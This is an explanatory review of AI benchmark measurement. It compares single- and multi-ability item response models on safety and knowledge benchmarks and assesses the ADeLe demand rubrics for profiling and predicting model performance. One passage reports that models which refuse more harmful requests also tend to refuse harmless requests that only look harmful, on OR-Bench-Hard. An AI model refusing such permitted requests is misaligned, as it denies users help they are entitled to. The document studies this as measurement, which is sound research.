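Stewart and colleagues made the most detailed comparison using hidden answers. Their data come from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety results, and include models released as late as November 2025. Two language models judged each response to a harmful request, and a response passed only if both gave it the top safety rating. The researchers used five random splits, each hiding a fifth of the answers. They ran each fit from 20 random starting points and kept the result that best matched the training answers.

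| Abilities | Formula | Numbers estimated | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rasch | 479 | 0.330 |
| 1 | Three-parameter | 1,275 | 0.322 |
| 3 | Two-parameter, items free to load on any ability | 2,631 | 0.284 |
| 3 | Rasch, items grouped by form of request | 641 | 0.263 |
| 3 | Two-parameter, items grouped by form of request | 1,039 | 0.258 |
| 7 | Two-parameter, items grouped by type of harm | 1,363 | 0.255 |

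A log-loss of 0.322 means that the formula typically gave the actual outcome a probability of e^(−0.322) = 72%, and a log-loss of 0.258 means 77%. The extra abilities improved prediction as well as fit. In all five splits, the formula with three grouped abilities did better from its worst starting point than the best one-ability formula did from its best. The average Brier score also fell, from 0.096 to 0.078.

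The version with free loadings is harder to interpret. It should fit at least as well as the grouped version, but the published AIC values imply a training log-loss of about 0.243, against 0.225 for the grouped version. The fitting procedure probably missed the best solution, as it seems to have done for the two-parameter model with one ability. The Rasch versions are the safest comparison because they have no discriminations to estimate. With them, using several abilities instead of one lowers the loss from 0.330 to 0.263 and adds only 162 parameters.

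Much of the gain seems to come from the copyright items, which ask a model to reproduce protected text. Estimated abilities on direct requests and on requests embedded in a longer scenario correlate at 0.79, but they correlate with the copyright ability at only 0.45 and 0.60, respectively. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, the loss was 0.293 with one ability and 0.278 with two. Two abilities still did better on all five new splits, but the gain was less than a quarter of the original, though this fraction is approximate because the two comparisons use different baselines. If copyright results depend mostly on memorised text, as the researchers suspect, the large gain came mainly from separating two different tests that share a name.

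Modelling several abilities instead of one also removed most of an apparent difference between developers. When OpenAI and Anthropic models were matched on a single ability, they differed on 13 of the 398 items. With separate abilities for the three forms of request, they differed on only one. The single scale may have mixed up different behaviours. But the researchers acknowledge that the separate abilities, which are estimated from the same items, could also have absorbed real differences between the companies.

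### A tiny gain on MMLU

Paquin and Jain used MMLU to compare a single ability with two, one for STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and one for everything else. MMLU's designers had already assigned the subjects to these groups, so the researchers couldn't choose a division that suited their data. They hid 703,696 answers, 5% of the total.

The two-ability formula predicted the hidden answers better by a total of 243.6 nats, the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms. That is an average of about 0.00035 nats per answer, compared with 0.064 on HarmBench. If the one-ability formula gave a 60% probability to what happened, the two-ability formula would typically give about 60.02%. Because there are so many answers, the difference is still more than eight times its standard error, but it is too small to notice when deciding whether to trust a model on a particular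 question.

The reason is that the two abilities have a correlation of 0.965. After the researchers put both on the same scale, the two differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation in 83.5% of models. A few models have much larger gaps, such as Qwen2-72B, which is 0.88 standard deviations stronger in STEM than in other subjects. Such models have little effect on the average gain over all hidden answers, although they may be the ones that a buyer looking for help with mathematics most wants to find.

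Paquin and Jain estimate how much using the overall score matters in practice by looking at its top 50 models. Of these, 22% are not among the top 50 in STEM. But the STEM part is much shorter than the whole test, so its ranking is noisier. Rankings based on random sets of items of the same length left out about 14% of the overall top 50, and rankings based on random groups of whole subjects left out 22%. The STEM result therefore isn't good evidence that STEM is a distinct ability.

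MMLU probably gives a different result from HarmBench because both its halves consist of multiple-choice questions, and larger or better-trained models do better on both. HarmBench combines behaviours that depend on different parts of training, so a model that refuses requests for weapons advice may not refuse requests for song lyrics. Whether it helps to measure several abilities instead of one seems to depend at least as much on what a benchmark combines as on the models themselves.

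### Evidence from fit alone

Other recent studies infer the number of abilities from the structure of existing results. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability separately for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

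Some benchmarks load on the first factor with opposite signs. Models that refuse more of the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, where a model should answer harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Averaging the three scores would partly cancel out the main difference between the models. A single ability can still represent this trade-off if OR-Bench-Hard has a negative loading on it. Truthfulness is a stronger reason to include another ability, because its correlation with refusal strictness is only 0.01.

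Sharma and Nadela (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, find the opposite for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A single reasoning factor dominates the answers of 29 models, and subject labels explain only 3.5% of the variance in the leading components. After Sharma and Nadela removed the effect of overall ability, questions from the same subject were no more closely related than questions from different subjects. Their simulations suggest that 29 models are enough to detect clearly distinct subject abilities but not small differences.

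The same analysis found that the test is most precise for models of moderate ability and much less precise for above-average models, including the strongest. A test can therefore measure a single ability and still measure it poorly for the models people care about most.

### Adding people to the scale

The case for several abilities is much stronger when the comparison includes people, because a single ability can't explain why people outscore many models on one test and score below them on another. Average people solve almost all the abstract puzzles in the first ARC-AGI benchmark but score near chance on GPQA's science questions, and many models do the reverse.

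A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore describes each test taker by four abilities. The test takers include nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. Like the original index, the extension uses whole benchmark scores, and it allows strength in one ability to offset weakness in another. Its developers also tried a version in which every ability had to be sufficient, but the fitting procedure did not converge.

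The four abilities are named after the benchmarks that depend most exclusively on each one: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The best models are above every human level on the science axis. On WMDP Chemistry, domain experts score 43% and the best model scores 81%. The developers note that such tests mainly reward recalling a wide range of facts, which is different from doing science. Human experts are still ahead on abstract puzzles.

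These results rest on very little data. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test taker, and the developers estimated four abilities for each. Repeated runs produced different axes until the developers assumed that experts are at least as good as less expert people on every ability, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the one before. With three abilities, the runs disagreed even under both assumptions.

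The developers tested predictions by leaving out one score at a time. On this test, the four-ability version beat the single-ability one by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33. It beat a four-ability version without the two assumptions by about 107 points, so most of the improvement came from the extra abilities. The gain is convincing, but it doesn't show how much better four abilities would be for models alone, because the single-ability version also had to cover the puzzle benchmarks. The developers normally leave these out of a one-ability scale because people find them so much easier than models do.

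Some positions on the axes remain uncertain. In four of the ten final runs, the human levels were much lower on the agentic axis, though these runs fit the scores equally well. This difference shifts the projected dates when models overtake people by a few months to several years. Recent models' positions on the legacy QA axis come mostly from the assumptions, because nobody has run that axis's most characteristic benchmarks on them.

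### Why hidden answers are an easy test

The HarmBench and MMLU studies hid random cells in a table of models and items, and the four-ability ECI left out single cells in a table of test takers and benchmarks. In each case, the fit still included other results for the same model and for the same item or benchmark. On HarmBench, about 318 answers from a typical model remained visible for estimating its abilities.

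Evaluators usually face a new model, a new developer or a new task, and each needs a different test. They rarely need to fill in a gap like this.

| Hidden results | What the analyst still knows | Real problem it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Other answers from the model and other models' answers to the item | Filling gaps in a table |
| Most answers from whole models | The items' difficulties and loadings | Testing a new model briefly |
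| Whole model families | How other developers' models behave | A new developer or training method |
| Whole items or benchmarks | The models' abilities | A new task |

Hiding answers at random can especially overstate the benefit of extra abilities. The HarmBench data include 21 OpenAI models, several of which are versions of the same system in different sizes. If those models tend to refuse the same type of request, an extra ability can capture that pattern in the visible answers and improve predictions of the hidden ones. The pattern is real, but it may not help predict the answers of a model from a company that trained its systems differently.

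Some studies check their results more strictly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues evaluated their shortened safety tests on models left out of the fit, using 20 random splits that each set aside a quarter of the models. They found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough for several of the individual benchmarks.

*CogBattery* (2026) goes further by leaving out one whole model family at a time, using 54 models from 23 families. It first predicts a model's score on one of 13 cognitive tasks from the main component of the other 12. It then adds the model's results on closely related tasks and measures how much the prediction error falls. This directly tests whether a profile adds useful information beyond general ability, although it predicts whole task scores instead of single answers.

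*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) hides about a tenth of the answers that 100 models gave to BIG-Bench Hard. It compares a baseline that already allows for differences across tasks and correct answers with a two-dimensional description of how models and items interact. This baseline makes the test more demanding. Because it already accounts for some models being better at some tasks, the two dimensions can improve on it only by capturing patterns among individual items that the task labels miss.

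None of these tests predicts answers to a wholly new item.

### How many abilities the data can support

A formula with one ability needs fewer estimates, and estimates that seem accurate in one setting often fail in another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares only one-ability formulas, so it shows which parts of a formula carry over between languages but not whether extra abilities help. The data come from about 100 models, each with fewer than 20 billion parameters, that answered mathematical word problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in seven.

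The researchers fitted each language separately and compared the results using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the items are in the same order in every language and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. With the two-parameter formula, W on the mathematical problems was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. The low agreement on discrimination is a reason for caution about formulas with several abilities, because their loadings take the place of discrimination.

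They also tested how well a shorter test transfers between languages. Using 80% of the models, they chose the most informative half of the items in one language, then checked whether the remaining models' ranking on those items matched their ranking on the full test in another language. For MMLU, the median rank correlation was 0.88 with the Rasch formula, 0.78 with the two-parameter formula and 0.73 with the three-parameter one. The more complex formulas had fitted the answers better within most languages, but this advantage did not carry over to other languages. On the mathematical problems, the correlation was around 0.95 with all three formulas. Choosing items by average accuracy did about as well as the Rasch formula on both tests, so the results are more a reason for caution about complex formulas than a reason to use IRT.

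Giving each model an extra ability for each language would probably solve only part of the problem. After the researchers allowed for some languages being harder overall, 48% of the mathematical problems were still significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shift across all the problems they tested was 1.14 logits, enough to move a 50% chance of success to 24% or 76%. Translation affects these problems differently, so a general weakness in a language such as Swahili can't account for every shift.

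Discrimination estimates can be unstable even within one language. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their set of models into two halves, used one half to find the 25 most discriminating items, and re-estimated those items' discriminations on the other half. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Using priors raised this to 68%. Many items had looked highly informative partly by chance, and estimating several loadings per item would create more opportunities for such errors.

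The precision of a new model's ability estimate also depends on how many items the model answers. Under the Rasch formula, an item that the model has a 50% chance of passing adds 0.25 to the precision, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total precision. Thirty such items testing one ability give a standard error of 1/√7.5 = 0.37. If they test three unrelated abilities with ten items each, the standard error for each ability is 1/√2.5 = 0.63, which is large on a scale where the models' standard deviation is about 1. With 300 items, the standard errors fall to 0.12 and 0.20, which makes it much more practical to estimate the abilities separately.

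Correlated abilities can be estimated from fewer answers, because an item that tests one also gives some information about the others. But the higher the correlation, the less useful it is to report the abilities separately, as MMLU shows. Weakly correlated abilities are the most useful to report separately, but they also need the most answers.

A single ability scale is sensible for tracking overall progress from a handful of benchmark scores per model, as the ECI does. It is poorly suited to judging whether a model has become safer, because the scale can rise while something important gets worse, as happened with Amber's truthfulness. With several hundred answers per model, an evaluator can fit separate scales for behaviours such as truthfulness and refusal, provided each has enough items.

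## How the ADeLe scales turn task demands into ability profiles

Item response formulas estimate an item's difficulty from many models' answers to it. ADeLe uses written rubrics instead, so an evaluator can rate an item that no model has answered and build a model's profile without results from other models. Zhou and colleagues released the method as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They rate what each item requires on every scale, test a model on the rated items, and estimate the level on each scale at which the model starts to fail more often than it succeeds.

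### The scales

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
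| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality; volume |
| Separate measure | Unguessability, from 0 to 100 |

The cognitive scales come from an older list of 14 abilities, which drew on research on human psychology, animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues dropped abilities that text can't test, such as auditory processing, and split some of the others. For example, comprehension and expression became two scales because some tasks require understanding a text but not writing one.

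The extraneous scales cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Atypicality measures how unlikely the item is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in other tests, because a model may have memorised a familiar item. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need to complete the item. If an exercise contains ten easy additions and all ten answers must be right, a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass about 60% of such exercises, even though the exercise requires no more arithmetic ability than a single addition. Unguessability is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75 for a question with four options.

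### What a level means

Each of the 18 demand scales runs from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Its rubric describes each level and gives three example items per level. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

Zhou and colleagues tie the levels to the share of people who could answer an item, so that a 4 on one scale is comparable with a 4 on another. An item's level is the smallest number l for which a random group of 10ˡ people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. (The preprint has "highest" instead of "smallest", which can't be right because larger groups always have a better chance.) By this rule, between about 0.3% and 3% of people could answer a level-3 item, and between about 0.03% and 0.3% could answer a level-4 item.

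The rule came from statistics on how many people complete each stage of education. Zhou and colleagues extended it to the other scales as a rule of thumb, without giving the items to people. One of their examples fits the rule badly. They suggest that the Sally-Anne task might be level 4 for social cognition. In this task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker has to work out where Sally will look for it. Under the rule, at most about three people in a thousand could answer a level-4 item, but most children pass the Sally-Anne task by about age five.

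Checking the levels against human performance would require giving rated items to a large sample from a clearly defined population. Without such data, there is little reason to assume that level 4 is equally rare on every scale, or that a model with an ability of 4 matches any particular share of people. Comparing two models on the same scale is safer because any error in the human anchor affects both.

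The fitted curves support comparing differences between demand levels, but not ratios. Zhou and colleagues also make the stronger claim that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3, which they explain as the log odds of success halving when the level doubles. But the log odds don't halve on their curves. For a model with an ability of 4 on a curve with a slope of 1, they are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4.

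### Collecting and rating the items

The items come from 20 benchmarks, including law-school admission tests, olympiad mathematics, chemistry, medical calculations and questions about dates. Zhou and colleagues excluded any benchmark on which models at about GPT-4's level scored 75% or more. They also excluded tasks that had fewer than four answer options or that software could not grade reliably. They took up to 500 items from each of 63 tasks, for a total of 21,996.

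They then removed about 16% of these because GPT-4o judged the recorded answer wrong, the question subjective or the wording ambiguous. This filter was cautious. A researcher who reviewed 50 items that GPT-4o had flagged for a wrong answer agreed on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about the rest. They removed about a further 12% because two grading models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly, which left 16,108 items. The grading is probably accurate as a result (a manual check of 100 grades found 98 correct), but the battery contains few of the open-ended tasks that people often use language models for.

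Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the items, giving it one rubric and one item at a time. They told it to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. Rating 16,108 items on 18 scales produced 289,944 ratings, which evaluators can reuse for every model they test.

### How well the ratings agree

Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings on 50 items per scale, including at least three items from each level. Three of them independently rated each item. If their scores differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise, they used the majority score.

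Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and about 0 when their scores are as spread out as random choices. Before any discussion, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.70 for social-science knowledge to 0.91 for natural-science knowledge and two other scales. Agreement between their final scores and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86. On a six-level scale, these averages imply typical spreads of about 0.7 of a level among the human raters and 0.6 between their final scores and GPT-4o's.

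The preprint calls the 0.86 a Spearman correlation in one place and r_WG in others. A Spearman correlation would show only that the people and GPT-4o put the items in a similar order, and it could be high even if one of them consistently gave higher ratings. The 0.86 is an r_WG value, because Zhou and colleagues compare it in the *Nature* supplement with r_WG values for two other rating models, DeepSeek-V3, which averaged 0.83, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 0.74.

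These figures show that people who know the project can apply the rubrics fairly consistently, and that GPT-4o's ratings are close to theirs. They don't show that outsiders would agree as closely. The average also includes many easy cases. In the social-cognition sample, the human raters and GPT-4o both rated about half of the items 0, and raters can agree more easily that a chemistry question needs no social cognition than on whether a story needs level 3 or level 4.

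GPT-4o's rating of an individual question can be far from the human rating. For one multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, human raters gave a 0 for applied-science knowledge and GPT-4o gave a 4. GPT-4o's ratings can also change when the answer options are reordered. When Zhou and colleagues did this for 200 questions, the average r_WG between its old and new ratings was 0.92, but it was only 0.74 for everyday knowledge.

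GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so it could have misjudged the demands of the items it could not solve. To check, Zhou and colleagues correlated the gaps between its ratings and people's ratings with its failures. The average correlation over the 18 scales was −0.06, and they conclude that the gaps and failures are mostly unrelated. Correlations on individual scales, however, ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied-science knowledge. With 50 items per scale, about one correlation in 18 should fall outside ±0.28 by chance, and five did. The signs are mixed, so there is no general bias, but the check doesn't rule out a problem on particular scales.

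### What benchmarks require

The ratings show what a benchmark requires even before anyone tests a model on it. Zhou and colleagues call the distribution of an item set's ratings on every scale its demand profile. For example, a Chinese civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly every other scale, so a low score could have many causes. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time make such uniformly low demands that they can't separate good models from very good ones.

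For the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues rated 12 benchmarks that other researchers had used to argue about whether language models can reason. Most items in MATH500, a widely used set of competition problems, need only level 2 to 3 reasoning, so a high score is weak evidence of advanced reasoning. RIMO, a set of olympiad problems, has one version that requires a number and another that requires a proof. Models do worse on the proofs, which RIMO's creators attributed to weak mathematical reasoning. But Zhou and colleagues found that the proofs also require much more verbal expression.

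OlymMATH, another olympiad benchmark, has an easy half and a hard half. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model) solves 61.8% of the easy half and 13.3% of the hard half. Zhou and colleagues explain the drop by a shift in reasoning demands from mostly level 3 towards level 4, close to the model's ability, where its success rate falls fastest. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the drop is about 2.4 on the log-odds scale for a shift of less than one level. A single ability could explain that only if success fell very steeply as demand rose. More likely, several demands rise together, or the hard problems are harder in ways the ratings don't measure.

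### Assigning items to scales

Nineteen measures with six levels each give about 600 trillion possible combinations of demands, so no test could cover them all. Zhou and colleagues therefore look at one scale at a time. Items that require only one ability would be ideal for this, but they hardly exist.

The analysis instead uses "dominant slices", in which an item counts towards a scale only if it has no higher rating on any other scale. The ratings of three example items show where each one would count.

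| Item | Highest rating | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| A question about population | 2 | Identifying relevant information |
| A question about a Baron Todd | 3 | Attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality |
| A question about a 58-year-old man | 5 | Applied-science knowledge |

All three items are rated 2 for identifying relevant information, but only the population question counts towards that scale. The Baron Todd question has three tied ratings, so a wrong answer lowers a model's results on three scales. The question about the 58-year-old man also needs natural-science knowledge at level 4, but a wrong answer counts only against applied science.

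### From success rates to an ability

For each scale, this gives up to five success rates, one for each level from 1 to 5. Level 0 never has any items because every item requires something. Zhou and colleagues then fit a falling S-shaped curve:

P(success) = σ(k(a − d))

Here d is the demand level, a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and k is how steeply success falls as demand rises. The formula resembles the two-parameter item response formula, but it describes how one model does on many items rather than how many models do on one item.

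The fit gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 items and less weight to levels with fewer. Zhou and colleagues also add an artificial point of zero success at level 20, with as much weight as all the real points combined. This forces the curve to fall eventually, even for a model that does almost equally well at every level tested.

The reported ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. For strong models, this is almost the same as a, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, the area is 4.02 when a is 4, but 1.31 when a is 1. When a is −1, meaning the model succeeds less than half the time even at level 0, the area is still 0.31. Using the area avoids negative abilities, but for the weakest models it only approximates the level with 50% success. Some of those models also fail easy items because they repeat the prompt instead of answering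 it, which lowers their abilities on every scale.

The natural-science items for Llama-3.1-405B range from demand level 2 to 5. Because the fit weights each level equally, adding 500 copies of every level-5 item leaves the model's ability at 4.3, but its accuracy falls below 40%. Nearly the whole test would then be level-5 items, so the model's success rate at that level must be below about 40%.

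An ability profile lists a model's abilities but not the slopes. If two models both have an ability of 4, with slopes of 2 and 0.5, their chances of success at level 3 are 88% and 62%. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with level-3 work would also need to know the slope. In the 15 models tested, the slopes are high for attention and for calibrating knowns and unknowns, but lower for social-science knowledge.

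### Whether a profile depends on other models

Zhou and colleagues describe their profiles as "completely independent of other LLMs". This is true of how the profiles are calculated, so an evaluator can compare a model tested this year with one tested two years ago, as long as the items and ratings stay the same.

Other models did influence the test itself. The battery excludes benchmarks that were easy for models at about GPT-4's level. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped decide which items to keep, and GPT-4o rated the items' demands. A different rating model would produce a somewhat different profile from the same answers, so a laboratory that used its own could not be sure its profiles were comparable with the published ones.

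The profile also depends on the mix of items. For example, if Llama does worse on level-5 natural-science items that also need level-5 quantitative reasoning, adding copies of only those items would lower its success rate at level 5 and therefore its measured natural-science ability.

Some evidence suggests that profiles are not very sensitive to the mix of items. To test a shorter battery, Zhou and colleagues identified items whose ratings were almost identical to those of their ten nearest neighbours and randomly removed 90% of these items. This cut the battery to 6,179 items and made common combinations of demands much less dominant, but the 15 models' profiles hardly changed. However, the remaining items came from the same 20 benchmarks. A harder test would compare profiles from two batteries with no benchmark in common.

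### Correlated demands and uneven models

Many demands rise together across the battery. The Zhou group found two correlations above 0.8, both involving the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction. That scale is also strongly related to logical reasoning and to the three scales for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Some of the 18 scales may therefore measure the same thing.

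Zhou and colleagues don't think correlated scales should be merged, because even a correlation of 0.8 leaves room for items that need a lot of one ability and little of the other, and because the correlations depend on which benchmarks they chose. These are good reasons to keep the scales separate in principle, but they don't help measure the abilities separately with the present battery, where few items need one ability without the other.

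The problem is worst for models with uneven abilities. Suppose a model knows formal science up to level 5 but can reason logically only up to level 2, and is tested on 100 items that require formal-science knowledge at level 4. If 80 of the items also require logical reasoning at level 4, the model fails those 80 and solves the other 20. Its success rate of 20% would suggest a formal-science ability well below 4. If only 20 of the items required that much logical reasoning, its success rate would be 80% and its estimated ability would be above 4, even though its knowledge is the same.

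The dominant-slice rule doesn't prevent this, because it allows other demands to be as high as the one being measured. In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their slices depend on the correlations in the battery and may be poorly calibrated when items mix several demands. They recommend adding purer items. For forecasts on individual items, they use a separately trained predictor, which partly avoids the problem.

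The error also makes an uneven model's profile look flatter than it should, because a weakness in one ability lowers the estimates for others that usually accompany it. A flat profile is therefore weak evidence that a single general ability explains a model's results. A large gap between two closely related scales is more convincing evidence of uneven abilities, because the error tends to shrink such gaps.

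### Social cognition and very hard items

Some scales have much less data than others. Most items need no social cognition, and the estimates for that scale rest on only about 300 items. If these were spread evenly over five levels, there would be 60 per level, and a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues advise caution about their results on this scale. The battery also tests social cognition only through written questions, so a high ability on this scale is weak evidence of how a model would handle a negotiation or a distressed user.

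The top category of every scale covers everything from level 5 upwards, and few items reach it. An ability above 5 is therefore an extrapolation beyond the rated levels, and it can be very sensitive to small changes in success rate. Suppose a model solves 80% of items at level 4 and 70% at level 5. A logistic curve through those two points falls to 50% at about level 6.6, which is the model's estimated ability. If the model solved 75% at level 5 instead, the estimate would be about 8.8. The difference of five percentage points could easily be noise on a scale with few hard items, but it would raise the estimate by more than two levels.

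The December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, already solved 84% of the battery. A stronger model's profile would depend more on the shape of the curve and the artificial zero at level 20.

Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder items and a second rubric that would sort items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. They expect this to have little effect on the profiles of older, weaker models, which would fail nearly all the new items. Estimates for models with abilities above 5 could change considerably, because they are now extrapolated and the harder items would allow them to be measured.

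## How well ADeLe demands predict success on unseen tasks

Demand ratings could in principle predict success on tasks that no model has tried. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 15 models on their battery: six from OpenAI, five Llama 3 models from Meta, and four Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All date from January 2025 or earlier. The weakest, Babbage-002, solved 10% of the items, while o1 solved 84%.

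### Three ways to predict success

For each model, the researchers trained an assessor, a random forest that uses an item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability to estimate the probability that the model will solve it. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the logical-reasoning rating is above 3, to match an item with a group of similar training items. The tree's forecast is the share of that group that the model solved, and the forest averages the forecasts of all its trees.

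The random forest learns which combinations of demands the model can handle from the demand ratings and the model's past results, without using its ability profile. Its accuracy is therefore direct evidence that the ratings contain information about difficulty, but only indirect evidence that the 18 ability levels describe the model well. An untrained formula, described later, tests the profile itself.

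The two baselines use an item's text instead of its ratings. One is another random forest, which takes the average of the item's GloVe word embeddings as input. These embeddings are lists of numbers, and words used in similar ways have similar lists. Averaging discards word order, so "A beats B" and "B beats A" produce the same input. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) to predict from the full text whether a particular model would succeed.

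Training and testing the demand-based forest for one model takes about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. The 4 seconds don't include the time GPT-4o takes to rate the items.

### Results on random items, new tasks and new benchmarks

The researchers ran three tests. The easiest was the in-distribution test, in which they split the items at random into ten parts and predicted success on each part from the other nine. In the second test they held out whole tasks, and in the third they held out whole benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC, with the expected calibration error in brackets.

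| Test | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.838 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.811 (0.024) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.038) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

The averages weight each model by its accuracy on the battery, so o1 counts about eight times as much as Babbage-002. The AUROCs for demand ratings, and their calibration errors on new tasks and benchmarks, come from the *Nature* version. The other figures come from the preprint, whose averages for the demand ratings differ from *Nature*'s by at most 0.002.

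On random items, the fine-tuned Llama ranks successes and failures as well as the demand-based forest does, and slightly better for ten of the 15 models. It is ahead for only two models on new tasks and for none on new benchmarks. The demand-based forest has the lowest average calibration error in all three tests.

Suppose a model can handle 70% of a firm's requests, and the firm passes the 20% with the lowest predicted chance of success to a person. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.747 would raise the model's success rate on the remaining requests to about 77%. An AUROC of 0.838 would raise it to about 81%, and perfect forecasts to 87.5%. The forecasts for new benchmarks would therefore help the firm choose which requests to pass on, but the model would still get more than a fifth of the remaining requests wrong.

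People may not predict AI performance any better. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of model. The demand-based forest ranks items least well for the six models trained to reason at length before answering, the kind that developers have since concentrated on. On new benchmarks, its AUROC is only 0.676 to 0.728 for these models, compared with 0.826 for GPT-4o and 0.818 for Llama-3.1-405B. It barely outperforms the fine-tuned Llama at ranking items for o1 (0.710 against 0.704) and the largest distilled Qwen model (0.703 against 0.696). Its forecasts for o1 are still much better calibrated, with an error of 0.015 compared with 0.095.

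### Why the forecasts get worse on new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues give two main reasons for the drop. The first is that the benchmarks require quite different mixtures of demands, so holding one out, such as the chemistry benchmark ChemLLMBench, can leave the forest with few similar items to learn from. They expect a battery with better coverage to raise accuracy on new benchmarks to the level for randomly held-out items. The second reason is that the battery has too few very hard items.

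The shortage of hard items could limit prediction accuracy for strong models in general, but it doesn't easily explain why accuracy falls on new benchmarks, because all three tests use the same items. On random items, o1 has an above-average AUROC of 0.853.

Another possible reason is that some of the accuracy on random items comes from recognising which benchmark an item belongs to. Suppose a battery has two benchmarks of 100 items each, and a model solves 90% of one and 30% of the other. A predictor that can identify only an item's benchmark will forecast 90% for every item in the first and 30% for every item in the second, which gives an AUROC of 0.81 over all 200 items. If the analyst holds out each benchmark in turn, the predictor can learn only from the other one. It then forecasts 30% for the easy benchmark and 90% for the hard one, and its AUROC falls to 0.19.

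A weaker version of this effect may explain why the forest that uses word embeddings fell below chance on new benchmarks. Words reveal an item's subject and format better than its difficulty. The forest's AUROC was below 0.5 for the seven most accurate models and above 0.5 for the other eight. Without the weighting, its average would be 0.52. Either way, it has almost no ability to rank items from new benchmarks, so comparing the demand ratings with it shows little about them.

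The explanation assumes that the researchers pooled the forecasts from different benchmarks before calculating AUROC, as they did for their calibration plots on random items. If so, part of the 0.747 for demand ratings would come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. That helps a buyer decide what kind of work to give a model, but a firm that screens requests for a single new task needs an accurate ranking within that task. A pooled AUROC could be high even if the rankings within each benchmark were poor. A separate AUROC for each held-out benchmark would show how accurate those rankings are.

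Zhou and colleagues argue that their results understate how well the ratings can predict success, because some outcomes are impossible to predict from an item's demands. A model may guess correctly, repeat a memorised answer, or answer the same question differently on another attempt. Two phrasings of a question can also get the same ratings but different answers. Errors in grading and rating add noise. These problems also limit accuracy on random items, so they help explain why even the best AUROC is well below 1, but they don't explain the further drop on new benchmarks.

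### Better rubrics or a better reader

In the first table, the ADeLe method uses GPT-4o to apply its rubrics to the items, while the baselines use averaged word embeddings or a much smaller language model. Some of the ADeLe method's advantage could come from GPT-4o being better at judging difficulty, whatever rubric it uses.

Other results in the supplement help separate the two. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with ratings from DeepSeek-V3 and from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as the fine-tuned baseline. They also asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained a random forest on that rating alone.

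| Input | Random items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings, GPT-4o | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 19 ratings, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| 19 ratings, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| Item text, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| One difficulty rating, GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

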